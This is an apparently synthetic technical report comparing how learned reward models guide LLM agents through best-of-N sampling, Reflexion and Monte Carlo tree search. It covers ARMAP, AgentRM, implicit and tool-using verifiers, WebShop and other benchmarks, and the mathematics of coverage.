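# Using Learned Reward Models to Guide LLM Agents: Best-of-N Sampling, Reflexion and Monte Carlo Tree Search Compared

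## Agents, reward models and search: the background

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program that carries out a task by letting a language model choose actions, such as typing a search query or clicking a button, and feeding the results back to the model. Reward-guided search is one way to improve such an agent's results without retraining it. The agent makes several attempts at the task, a second model trained for the purpose scores them, and a procedure called a planner uses the scores to decide which attempt to keep, retry or extend. *ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) paired the same learned scoring models with three well-known planners: best-of-N sampling, Reflexion and Monte Carlo tree search. This makes it a convenient starting point for comparing them, and later work has tested its findings under tighter controls.

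### A shopping task

In *WebShop* (2022), Yao, Chen and colleagues built a simulated online store, also called WebShop, from about 1.18 million real products. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. A correct purchase must be waterproof, have a soft sole, be the right colour and cost less than the limit.

The agent starts on a search page. The LLM reads the instruction and the text of the page and outputs an action, such as a search for "waterproof black and blue sneakers". The store returns a page of results. The LLM reads that page, the instruction and a history of the attempt so far, then outputs the next action, such as opening a product. From there it can read the description, pick a colour, go back, search again, or click Buy, which ends the attempt. This cycle of observation and action, repeated until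 the task ends, is the agent loop. Many agents also write a line or two of reasoning before they act, a design from *ReAct* (2022), which treats written thoughts as an extra kind of action.

The base model is the LLM that proposes the actions. A trajectory is the ordered record of every action and observation in one attempt.

Formally, the task is a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under incomplete information. It consists of sets of states $S$, actions $A$ and observations $O$, and a transition function $T: S \times A \to S$, which gives the state that follows each action. Given an instruction $x$ and a starting state $s_0$, the agent issues actions $a_1, \dots, a_N$ and receives observations $o_0, \dots, o_N$, which together form the trajectory $h$. The process is partially observable because the agent sees a web page but not the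 database behind it. The true result arrives only after the last action.

In WebShop that result is a number between 0 and 1:

$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{attributes matched} + \text{options matched} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{attributes asked for} + \text{options asked for} + 1}$$

The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ is low if the agent bought the wrong kind of product. For the sneakers, the denominator is 4, counting two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and the price. An agent that finds a perfect pair but forgets to select black and blue before clicking Buy scores 3/4.

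The store computes this number from product attributes that neither the agent nor the reward model has access to. A reward model is trained to estimate how well an attempt served the task from the instruction and the trajectory. Its estimate is written $R(x, h)$. Researchers call both numbers "reward", which causes confusion. The planner uses the estimate, but the benchmark grades the agent on the true value.

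### Why one attempt often fails

Running an agent greedily takes the least compute. The agent makes one attempt, and at each step it takes the output to which the base model assigns the highest probability. This works badly on long tasks, partly because the chance of at least one mistake grows with the number of steps. If each of ten steps goes right 90% of the time and the agent cannot repair a mistake, the whole attempt succeeds about 35% of the time.

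Some mistakes come very early. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. When GPT-4 wrote out its intermediate steps, around 60% of its attempts had already failed after the first step, or about three words. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, for instance, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9), but an attempt that opens with "4 + 9" leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. A model that writes from left to right and never backtracks will continue to a final answer even after such a mistake.

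An agent in a store or a house has an advantage here, since it can usually go back a page or put the wrong object down. But it has to notice that something is wrong, and a greedy agent may not. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) is a text version of household chores in which a failed command returns only the reply that nothing happens. A fully deterministic agent learns nothing from that reply and tends to issue the same bad command again. The WebShop team saw a similar problem: an agent that always takes its top choice can keep switching between two pages.

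Running a greedy agent a second time doesn't help, because in a deterministic environment it will do much the same thing again. The usual remedy is sampling, in which the model draws its output at random in proportion to the probabilities it assigns. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely outputs. Ten sampled attempts at the sneaker task will take different routes through the store, and one of them may well end with the right pair, but a person or a program then has to pick out that attempt.

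### Judging an attempt and producing one

The approach assumes that, for most agent tasks, "evaluation is easier than generation", as Chen and colleagues write in ARMAP. To buy the sneakers, the agent must think of a good query, choose among the results, read the product details and set the options in a sensible order. To judge the purchase, a reader needs only the final page and the four conditions. The difference is even clearer in the Game of 24, where finding an answer can take a long search but checking one takes a single line of arithmetic. Benchmark designers rely on this too. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) chose software repair for their language model benchmark, *SWE-bench*, because the problems are hard to solve but running the tests is enough to verify a solution.

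This premise is empirical, and it can fail. A bug fix is easy to verify with the right tests, but an agent working on a new bug usually doesn't have them. If the page for a pair of sneakers never uses the word "waterproof", the judge has to know something about materials. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (Chen, White and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work suggesting that LLMs may be worse at judging than at generating. In some of those studies, models without outside feedback rejected correct plans they had produced themselves.

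ARMAP's reward model most often failed by overlooking one of several conditions in an instruction. In one case it accounted for price and size but missed a requirement about fluoride that was buried in the product description. A different kind of error occurred in a simulated science lab, where it could not tell which animal had the shortest life span because it lacked the necessary biological knowledge. The first kind of error is more worrying, since checking a short list of conditions should be easy. Researchers have measured experimentally how good a reward model must be before search improves results.

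### Base model, reward model, planner

Chen, White and colleagues divide agents of this sort into three parts: a generator, a discriminator and a planning method. In this report's terms, the base model proposes actions, the reward model scores the results, and the planner decides what to sample next and what to return. An experimenter can swap one part and hold the other two fixed, which makes it easier to tell whether a good result came from the search, the reward model, or a base model that would have done fairly well alone.

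An outcome reward model scores a finished trajectory. A process reward model scores single steps or unfinished trajectories, so a planner can act on its scores before the attempt is over. Some systems train no reward model and instead ask a general-purpose LLM, called a prompted judge, for a score.

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest planner. The agent makes N complete, independent attempts, and the reward model scores each one. The planner returns the attempt with the highest score.

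Reflexion makes one attempt at a time. If the score is too low, an LLM writes a short note on what went wrong, and the note goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The original *Reflexion* (2023) used feedback from the environment, which reward-guided versions replace with the reward model's score.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of partial trajectories, in which each branch is a different next action. It repeatedly picks a branch, extends it, scores the result, and uses that score to update the values of the earlier steps. Its selection rule balances exploitation (choosing branches that have scored well) against exploration (choosing branches the search has rarely tried) (*SYMPHONY*, 2026).

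All three planners need an environment where a failed attempt does little harm. In a simulated store, the agent can buy ten pairs of shoes, keep the best and undo the other purchases, but on a real site it would have paid for all ten. Simulators also tend to be deterministic, so a tree search can return to an earlier page by replaying the same clicks, which isn't guaranteed to work on a live website.

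### Rewards at run time and rewards in training

Reward models are better known for their use in reinforcement learning, where a training procedure uses rewards to adjust a model's weights so that actions which led to high rewards become more likely. As *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains, this changes the model durably and across tasks, whereas a reward used in search guides the work on one problem without changing the model.

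The two also solve different optimisation problems, as Wei, Zhang and colleagues set out in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025). Training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss over a large body of examples. Search takes the weights as given and looks for a good answer to a single instruction $x$:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} R(x, h)$$

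Here $H_B$ is the set of trajectories that the planner can generate within its search budget $B$, which can be measured in trajectories, tokens, model calls or time. Best-of-N does exactly this, with the N samples as $H_B$. The reward model is trained beforehand, and the base model's weights stay fixed throughout.

In WebShop, Yao and colleagues first trained an agent to imitate human shoppers, then continued with reinforcement learning on the store's true reward. The average score rose from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but the share of fully correct purchases fell from 29.1% to 28.7%. The agent also took fewer steps, 4.8 on average instead of 9.4, and got worse at selecting options such as size and colour. This behaviour was now in the agent's weights, so changing it would have required more training.

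Search lets an agent pursue a different goal by changing the score. If the user wants a cheaper product, the planner can subtract the price from $R(x, h)$ before it compares trajectories. Search also works on models available only through an interface, without access to the weights, which was part of the motivation for ARMAP. However, search starts over with each new task, and nothing carries over unless someone collects the good trajectories and trains on them, as some people do.

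### The test environments

Most of the evidence on reward-guided search for agents comes from a handful of benchmarks. They differ in whether an almost-right attempt earns anything.

- WebShop, the simulated store, gives partial credit through the formula above. It also reports a success rate, which counts only purchases with a reward of exactly 1.
- ScienceWorld, from Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *ScienceWorld*, sets 30 kinds of elementary-school science task in a text world, such as finding out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It gives partial credit for subgoals along the way, on a scale from 0 to 1.
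- ALFWorld sets household chores, such as putting a washed apple in the fridge. In the text version that LLM agents use, an attempt succeeds or fails. Only the version with a simulated robot body adds a score for goals partly met.
- The Game of 24 is all or nothing. Each line of arithmetic counts as an action, and the usual test set is 100 of the harder puzzles from a public website.
- WebArena, the main web-browsing benchmark here, comes from Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*. It has 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system. Programs check whether the agent gave the right answer or left the site in the right state, by whatever route, and the task passes or fails. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses an audited release, WebArena-Verified, with stricter and more repeatable checks.
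- SWE-bench asks for repairs to real software: 2,294 reported issues from 12 Python projects. A repair counts only if every associated test passes, both those that the bug had broken and those that guard existing functions, so there is no partial credit. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) describes its successors, among them SWE-bench Verified, with more reliable test cases, and the harder SWE-bench Pro.

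Partial credit makes small improvements visible, but it can make an agent look more capable than it is. Yao and colleagues tested a rule with no learning, which pastes the whole instruction into the search box and buys the first result. It scored 45.6 out of 100 on WebShop but got only 9.6% of the purchases fully right. A planner that raises the average WebShop score by five points may have got more purchases fully right, or it may have moved many from half right to three-quarters right. ARMAP reports the average score for WebShop and the success rate for the Game of 24, so point gains on the two are not directly comparable.

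## How a reward model learns to score action sequences

A reward model learns from examples of good and bad attempts. Having people watch agents work and mark the results is slow, and every new environment would need new labels. Chen and colleagues instead used an LLM, Meta's open-weight Llama 3 70B, to invent the tasks, attempt them and produce the labels.

### Training pairs without human labels

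ARMAP starts with an observation from the environment, such as a page of the simulated store. The LLM reads it alongside a few sample tasks and proposes an instruction that an agent could carry out there. An agent running on the same LLM then attempts the task.

The agent often fails at the task it was given. For example, an agent told to buy waterproof sneakers may buy canvas ones. ARMAP keeps the trajectory, and the LLM summarises what the attempt accomplished and rewrites the instruction to match. If the new instruction asks for canvas sneakers, the trajectory becomes a correct example. This avoids the main difficulty of collecting good trajectories, because the LLM only has to describe what happened, which is easier than completing a task fixed in advance.

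In the last step, the LLM creates a failed trajectory by altering some of the actions in the good one so that the result no longer meets the instruction. In one WebShop pair, the instruction asks for two 4-ohm, 6-watt Bluetooth speaker units for under $50. In the good trajectory, the agent buys a 4-ohm, 6-watt pair for $28.36. In the bad one, it buys a 4-ohm, 20-watt pair for $42.66, and the trajectory includes written reasoning that the product fits. A model has to compare the wattages to tell the two trajectories apart.

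Other pairs are less instructive because ranking the bad trajectory below a competent attempt takes very little understanding of the task. In one ScienceWorld example, the task involves a jug in the greenhouse, but the bad trajectory connects a painting to the kitchen and then tries to connect the agent to a bathtub.

This procedure does not use the environment's true reward, so it can be used where no grader exists, but the LLM's mistakes go straight into the training data. If a rewritten instruction mentions a feature that the product lacks, the reward model learns from a failure labeled as a success. Chen and colleagues generated 2,436 pairs for WebShop, 4,064 for ScienceWorld and 37,885 for the Game of 24, using about 22 million tokens in all.

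### The pairwise loss

ARMAP's reward model is a version of VILA, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, so it can take screenshots as well as text. VILA normally produces words, so Chen and colleagues added a linear layer that turns its last internal state into a single number, the score $R(x, h)$. Screenshots helped only modestly. With Llama 70B as the base model, best-of-N on WebShop scored 62.0 with screenshots and 61.6 without them. With the smaller Mistral 7B, it scored 54.4 with screenshots and 51.3 without.

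Each training example consists of an instruction $x$, a good trajectory $h^+$ and a bad one $h^-$. Training minimises the average of

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, h^+) - R(x, h^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability that the good trajectory is better. Suppose the model gives the right speakers 1.2 and the wrong ones 0.4. The difference is 0.8, $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores are swapped, $\sigma(-0.8)$ is about 0.31 and the loss is 1.17. The gradient of the loss with respect to the difference has size $1 - \sigma$, so the misranked pair affects training more than twice as much as the correctly ranked one. Once the good trajectory scores 4 points higher, the loss is below 0.02 and the pair has almost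 no further effect.

The training loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two action sequences for the same instruction. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, so training doesn't fix a zero point, and the zero point can differ between instructions. If a sneaker purchase scores 1.2 and a speaker purchase scores 0.9, the sneaker purchase didn't necessarily go better.

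### What the training choices are worth

An alternative to pairing trajectories is to label each good one 1 and each bad one 0, then train the model to answer yes or no. Chen and colleagues tried this on ScienceWorld, and also tried using fewer pairs. The table compares the average best-of-N scores on the benchmark's "seen" tasks with the score from a single greedy attempt.

| Training of the reward model | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.8B |
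|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one greedy attempt) | 57.2 | 29.9 | 21.1 | 9.5 |
| Pairwise, all 4,064 pairs | 57.3 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 20.0 |
| Yes/no labels | 47.2 | 27.5 | 19.1 | 17.7 |
| Pairwise, 1/5 of the pairs | 52.1 | 31.4 | 22.6 | 17.9 |
| Pairwise, 1/25 of the pairs | 50.6 | 29.3 | 21.7 | 13.9 |

Yes/no training did worse than training on comparisons with every base model, and with three of the four it did worse than not searching at all. Chen and colleagues think this is because comparisons capture finer preferences. The drop is still surprisingly large, given that both versions learned from the same trajectories.

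They also conclude that performance does not fall dramatically with less data. That seems fair for Phi, the weakest base model, but it is too generous for Llama 70B. When a reward model trained on a fifth of the pairs (about 800) chose among ten Llama 70B attempts, the result was worse than one greedy attempt and slightly worse than the 53.9 that Llama 70B averages on a single sampled attempt. A strong base model's attempts probably differ in subtle ways, and a reward model trained on so little data can't rank them. The table has no error bars, so differences of about a point mean little, but these are larger.

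The choice of pretrained model also mattered. A 13-billion-parameter VILA raised the Llama 70B result from 57.3 to 61.2 but did not improve the results for Llama 8B or Phi. LLaVA, a related model of the same size, scored only 44.3. The LLM that generates the training data seems to matter less. When Phi generated the training pairs instead of Llama 70B, the best-of-N result with Llama 8B fell by one point, to 34.7.

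One ablation bears on the premise that judging is easier than doing. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter VILA as an agent on the good trajectories, and it scored 18.6 on ScienceWorld. When VILA was used instead as a reward model to choose among Phi's attempts, Phi scored 20.0. They see this as support for the premise, citing the larger gap they got with tree search. The support is weak because the agent had one attempt per task and the planners had up to ten.

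The failure cases show what the training pairs don't cover. Besides the overlooked fluoride requirement and the missing knowledge of animal life spans, they include an agent that had to buy a blackout shade and didn't get both the colour and the size right. The reward model gave more weight to colour, although a shade of the wrong size is unusable. Every ARMAP pair contrasts a success with a failure, so the training contains no information about which of two failures is worse. Planners often have to make that choice on WebShop, where a partly correct purchase earns partial credit. Chen and colleagues suggest adding training data with more complicated conditions and letting a prompted LLM adjust the scores with its general knowledge.

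### Scoring unfinished attempts

ARMAP trains an outcome reward model, since both trajectories in a pair are complete. A process reward model also has to say something about an attempt that is still under way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines the score of step $k$ as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the question $q$ and the steps so far:

$$r_k = P(\text{correct final answer} \mid q, s_1, \dots, s_k)$$

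A trajectory does not show this probability, so the labels must come from elsewhere. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) lists two usual sources: human judgements of each step and continuations sampled from that step. For agents, human labels exist mainly in small test sets such as *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers tool-using agents.

Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRM*, compared three ways of getting a scorer, all based on Llama 3 8B. They call the first explicit reward modelling. They fine-tuned an agent on expert demonstrations and let it explore the training tasks, building a tree of partial attempts for each one. From each new point in the tree, the agent played several continuations to the end, and the environment returned the true reward for each. The average became the value of that point. If four continuations from a product page earn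 1, 0.75, 0.75 and 0, the page is worth 0.625. The procedure then averages later values back into the earlier steps and discards points with too few visits. The reward model learns to predict the remaining values $V(s_t)$ by minimising the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\big(\hat{V}(s_t) - V(s_t)\big)^2$$

A prediction of 0.8 for the product page would add 0.175², or about 0.03, to the loss. Unlike the pairwise loss, this loss gives the score a definite scale, so a score of 0.625 means an expected reward of 0.625. That holds only for the agent that did the exploring, because a better agent would get a higher reward from the same page. The method also needs an environment that returns true rewards during training, which ARMAP does not need.

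Their second method, implicit reward modelling, needs no labels for individual steps. Xia and colleagues sampled 16 complete attempts per task and trained a language model $\pi_\theta$ so that $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ matched the true reward of the whole attempt, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference model and $\beta$ is a constant. The logarithm of an attempt's probability is a sum over its steps, so each step's term in the sum serves as its score. The third method is a prompted judge.

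The researchers tested each scorer with best-of-5 sampling on nine tasks, six of which were not in the reward models' training data. A single greedy attempt averaged 52.7.

| Scorer | Average | Tasks that fell below greedy (change in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit step values | 61.5 | PDDL planning games (−4.4) |
| Implicit rewards | 54.7 | ScienceWorld (−13.1), PDDL (−11.7), tool operation (−2.8) |
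| Prompted judge | 52.1 | ScienceWorld (−19.2), PDDL (−14.8), WebShop (−2.2), Jericho text games (−2.2) |

The averages hide some large losses. Both weaker scorers lowered scores substantially on ScienceWorld, a task family the implicit model had trained on. Even the explicit model could lower scores sharply with a different base model. When it chose among attempts by Qwen2.5 14B, the score on a set of database-query tasks fell from 80.0 to 48.3.

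The prompted judge may have chosen better than chance even though its score of 52.1 was below that of greedy decoding. Sampled attempts are often worse than greedy ones, and Xia and colleagues give no figure for choosing among the five at random. The judge was also a small model. In ARMAP, a prompted Llama 70B choosing among Phi's attempts raised the ScienceWorld score from under 10 to 16.0, compared with 20.0 for the trained reward model.

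More recent evidence fits the idea that training matters most when the judge would otherwise be weak. In *Seer*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter value model for agents that answer research questions on the web. They compared it with prompted scoring on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require tools, using four candidate actions at each decision. Switching to the trained model raised the accuracy of the smallest Qwen agent, with 4 billion parameters, from 16.5% to 38.8%. A 122-billion-parameter agent gained about one point, and the largest agent, with 397 billion, lost two points.

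Training does not guarantee that a reward model uses the right evidence. When Xia and colleagues removed the environment's responses from the input to their explicit reward model, the average score fell only from 61.5 to 61.2. Removing the agent's written reasoning instead gave 61.1, and removing both gave 58.3, so most of the score came from the list of actions. They see this as an opportunity to make the model faster. But a reward model that depends so little on the environment's responses is likely to miss an action that looked right but failed.

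### A step score from two existing models

Most current LLMs have already gone through reinforcement learning, so an implicit reward, the log-probability ratio between the trained model and its predecessor, exists without any further training. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* whether that ratio could score an agent's steps.

The answer depends on what reinforcement learning optimises. A common objective is the total reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. The policy $\pi^*$ that maximises it satisfies

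$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ and $Q^*(s, a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ there and continuing optimally. In a deterministic setting, such as writing out a proof, each action leads to one known next state $s'$, so $Q^*(s, a) = r(s, a) + V^*(s')$. Add up the log ratios along a whole attempt and the values cancel, because each state's value appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What is left is the total reward minus the value of the starting state. Since every attempt at a task starts from the same state, ranking attempts by the sum of the ratios is the same as ranking them by reward.

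An agent that talks to a customer or searches the web gets responses it can't fully predict. The correct equation is then $Q^*(s, a) = r(s, a) + \mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]$, where the expectation averages over the possible responses. The next step starts from the actual response, whose value usually differs from this average, so the terms no longer cancel.

Suppose an airline agent asks a customer why they want to cancel. Two answers are equally likely, one leaving a 90% chance of resolving the case and the other 30%. The log ratio for the question reflects the 60% average, whichever answer the customer gives. Over a whole attempt, the sum of the log ratios therefore differs from the total reward by the accumulated effect of luck, such as which answers the customer happens to give.

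Oh and colleagues use the difference $Q^* - V^*$, known in reinforcement learning as the advantage, instead of recovering the reward. It measures how much better an action is than what the agent could generally expect from that state. Because $Q^*$ already averages over the environment's responses, the equation holds however random the environment is. They call the log ratio used this way the progress advantage. If the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the log ratio is about 1.1. If the trained model gives it 0.1 instead, the log ratio is about −0.7. The token values still have to be combined. For best-of-N, averaging them within each step and then scoring the attempt by its lowest-scoring step worked well.

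Best-of-8 selection with the learned reward model was tested on four benchmarks covering tool use, WebShop shopping and airline customer service. With Gemma 4 4B, average success rose from 33.4% for greedy decoding to 38.8%; always choosing the best of the eight attempts would have given 45.4%. With Qwen3.5 9B, it rose from 54.6% to 62.1%, with a ceiling of 67.5%. When ThinkPRM 14B, a process reward model trained on multi-step reasoning, chose among the attempts instead, success was 33.6% with Gemma and 54.9% with Qwen, hardly better than choosing at random.

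Nearly all the gain came from two benchmarks. Qwen's success rate rose from 21% to 42% on WebShop and from 60% to 72% on the airline tasks. The method only matched greedy decoding on multi-turn tool calling, and it did worse with both models on AgentDojo, another tool-use benchmark. Oh and colleagues also chose the best way of combining token values separately for each task, which somewhat inflates the headline figures, though they report that a single fixed rule still beat the alternatives.

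The theory assumes a fully optimised model and its exact reference, and neither is available for most released models. To measure how much this matters, the researchers trained their own agent on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with no randomness, and selected from 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. With the true reference, the progress advantage picked a successful attempt for every puzzle. With an earlier base model as the reference, it beat random selection by only 4.1 points. On FrozenLake, where a move goes in the intended direction only 80% of the time, even the true reference fell far short of perfect selection. The derivation predicts this shortfall because the score measures the quality of the agent's decisions, while the benchmark counts how often the agent reaches the goal, which also depends on chance.

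The method also needs the token probabilities of both models, so in practice their weights must be open. However, the scoring model can be different from the model that acts.

### Reward models that check their verdicts

All the scorers so far work from a record of the attempt, which is sometimes misleading. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, studied agents that analyse data by writing code. One agent was supposed to draw a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map of planned roads. Its code ran without an error and saved an image, but the zone was missing. General-purpose process reward models marked the step correct.

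The same reward models also made the opposite mistake by penalising sensible behaviour as failure, such as when an agent guesses a column name, gets an error and then looks up the right name. On a subset of DABStep, a data-analysis benchmark, best-of-16 with ThinkPRM raised accuracy from 32.67% to 40.00%, but taking the most common answer was more accurate.

Qiu and colleagues trained DataPRM, a reward model with 4 billion parameters, on about 7,000 examples they built. Before scoring a step, DataPRM can run its own code to inspect files and intermediate results. It then labels the step as correct, wrong beyond repair, or a correctable mistake made while exploring. With best-of-N, DataPRM improved the agents' results by 11.28% on DABStep and 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench, and it outperformed a model 58 times its size that scored its own outputs.

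*Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent as the verifier for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The verifier starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the actions, from which an LLM has removed the reasoning of the agent being judged. If that isn't enough, it looks at earlier screenshots. If it still can't decide, it runs commands or uses the mouse and keyboard, for example to open the order page and check whether the book is there. It returns success or failure, with low, medium or high confidence.

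Cui and colleagues prompted Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to act as this verifier and gave it tools, rather than training a model. On desktop tasks attempted by the same model, its verdicts matched those of human evaluators 92.9% of the time, compared with 84.7% for the best judge that only read the trajectory. Most of the improvement came from letting the verifier use the interface. It agreed with the benchmark's own test scripts only 83.1% of the time, largely because the scripts reject some correct solutions.

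Checking like this takes many steps. The verifier averaged 17.4, compared with 28.5 for the agent, and a planner that compares eight attempts has to run eight verifications. The verifier also needs the environment as each attempt left it, and a careless check could alter the evidence. When the researchers repeated verifications to take a majority vote, they restricted the verifier to read-only actions.

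*AgentV-RL* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier trained to use tools, although for mathematics rather than agent tasks. The 4-billion-parameter model works through a solution forwards from the premises and backwards from the answer, running Python to check calculations. The score is the probability it assigns to the word "True" at the end. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it reached 79.0% accuracy when choosing among 128 solutions, compared with 72.4% for a prompted Qwen3 4B, from the same model family, and 55.4% for a conventional outcome reward model with 70 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, a specialised process reward model without tools did slightly better.

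### Which score suits which planner

Best-of-N requires less of a reward model than the other planners do. The model only has to give the better of two attempts at the same task a higher score, so the zero point and scale don't matter and a pairwise outcome model is enough. Yes-or-no verdicts are less convenient because they leave ties. If Cui and colleagues' verifier rejects every attempt, the planner picks one at random. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) addresses this for software repair by scoring each finished attempt against a weighted list of criteria, so a failed repair that got closer to the faulty code can rank above other failed repairs.

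Reflexion needs a score with a fixed meaning, because it stops when the score passes a threshold. Training with the pairwise loss doesn't produce such a score, so Chen and colleagues had to set the threshold separately for each task and base model. An estimate of the expected reward, like AgentRM's, is a more natural fit, since a threshold of 0.9 then means the same thing from one product to another.

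Tree search has to compare unfinished attempts, so it needs an estimate of how well each is likely to finish. An outcome model can score a partial trajectory, but it was trained only on complete ones. The scale of the scores also matters because the search adds an exploration bonus to them. A bonus of 0.5 is large relative to scores between 0 and 1 but trivial relative to scores in the tens.

Even a score designed for unfinished attempts may not be a probability of success. Zhou and colleagues trained the value model in *Seer* on targets of $0.95^{n}$ for a history that led to a correct answer $n$ rounds later, and 0 for one that led to a wrong answer. A history ten rounds from a correct answer therefore has a target of 0.60, while a history one round away has a target of 0.95. A middling score can mean either that the agent is probably wrong or that it is on course for a correct answer many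 rounds away. This ambiguity does little harm when the score is used to choose the next action, and the discount favours efficient routes, but the score would be misleading as a rule for when to stop.

An advantage is best suited to comparing actions from the same state, as a tree search does at every branch. Best-of-N can use it too, as Oh and colleagues showed, but only by combining many step scores into one, and the rule for combining them matters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* scores a whole response as a discounted sum of its step scores, with more weight on earlier steps. Without the discount, ten mediocre steps at 0.6 total 6.0, while four good ones at 0.9 total only 3.6. Taking the average removes this bias towards long attempts, and taking the minimum penalises an attempt for its worst step.

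### Changing the target at run time

Chen and colleagues measured what is lost by changing the goal during search. On WebShop with Llama 70B, they subtracted either the number of actions in the trajectory or the product's price from $R(x, h)$.

| Target, best-of-N | Actions | Price ($) | WebShop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R(x, h)$ | 4.7 | 102.2 | 62.0 |
| $R(x, h)$ − number of actions | 3.9 | 98.8 | 60.3 |
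| $R(x, h)$ − price | 5.0 | 65.5 | 57.5 |

The length penalty shortened the average attempt by almost one action and lowered the score by 1.7 points. The price penalty cut the average price by more than a third and lowered the score by 4.5 points, but the agent still scored higher than greedy decoding's 50.4. The results were similar with tree search.

The weights these targets give to actions and dollars are rather arbitrary. Under the pairwise loss, each extra unit of score multiplies the odds that one trajectory is better than another by about 2.7. Subtracting one unit per action is therefore reasonable. But the formula also subtracts one unit per dollar, so a ten-dollar saving offsets odds of about 22,000 to 1 that the cheaper trajectory is worse, and the planner would nearly always buy the cheapest product among its candidates. A user who wants a good pair of sneakers at a fair price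 would need to put a weight on the price term, and the right weight depends on how widely the particular reward model's scores are spread.

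## Best-of-N: sample many attempts and keep the highest-scoring one

Best-of-N uses the reward model only after the agent has finished all its attempts. For an instruction $x$, the procedure has four steps:

1. Start $N$ copies of the environment in the same initial state.
2. Run the agent once in each copy, sampling its outputs, until it finishes or reaches a step limit. This produces the trajectories $h_1, \dots, h_N$.
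3. Compute the score $R(x, h_i)$ of each trajectory.
4. Return the trajectory with the highest score and discard the others.

This plain form, which Chen and colleagues used in ARMAP, makes two demands on the environment.

The attempts must not affect one another, so each needs a fresh copy of the environment. This is trivial for a text game. A software agent needs the whole code repository and the right version of every library, which engineers usually package as a Docker image, a file from which a computer can start many identical, isolated workspaces. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) prepared 2,438 software-repair tasks this way in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. This took about 200 hours of human labour, and the images fill 6 terabytes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized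 Environments*, but only about 17% of the repositories they had selected for quality produced a working image.

The planner must also be able to discard the losing attempts. Software repair suits this well because each attempt ends in a patch (a list of changed lines), and the user can apply one patch and delete the rest.

### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. All $N$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance of at least one success is

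$$\text{coverage} = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

For $p = 0.2$, coverage is 67% with five attempts and 89% with ten. The fifth attempt adds about 8 percentage points and the tenth adds less than 3.

Best-of-N with an oracle, a scorer that knows the true result of each attempt, would succeed whenever at least one of the $N$ attempts did. The probability of this is called coverage. Picking an attempt at random succeeds with probability $p$, the success rate of a single attempt, however large $N$ is. A useful reward model gives a success rate between these two, and the difference between coverage and that rate is called the selection gap.

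Over a whole benchmark, coverage rises much more slowly than the formula implies if one simply plugs in the average success rate. Suppose half the tasks have $p = 0.4$ and the agent can't do the other half at all. The average is still 20%, but coverage is 46% with five attempts and 50% with ten, and it can never go higher. In general,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^N\big] \le 1-\big(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\big)^N$$

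because the curve flattens as $p$ grows. Repeated attempts are largely wasted on tasks the agent nearly always solves, and they can't make up for the tasks it never solves.

In practice, coverage is much lower than it would be if every task were equally hard. Pan and colleagues' agent repaired 20.6% of bugs with one attempt. If every bug had been equally hard, coverage would have been 84% with eight attempts and 97% with sixteen, but they measured 37.8% and 42.8%. An agent that Wu and colleagues trained for command-line tasks solved 35.3% of them with one attempt and 63% with at least one of sixteen. Equal difficulty would have given over 99%.

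### Diversity and cost

Sampling more attempts helps only if the attempts differ, and with greedy decoding (temperature 0) they are nearly identical. Raising the temperature makes them more varied but also leads to more careless mistakes.

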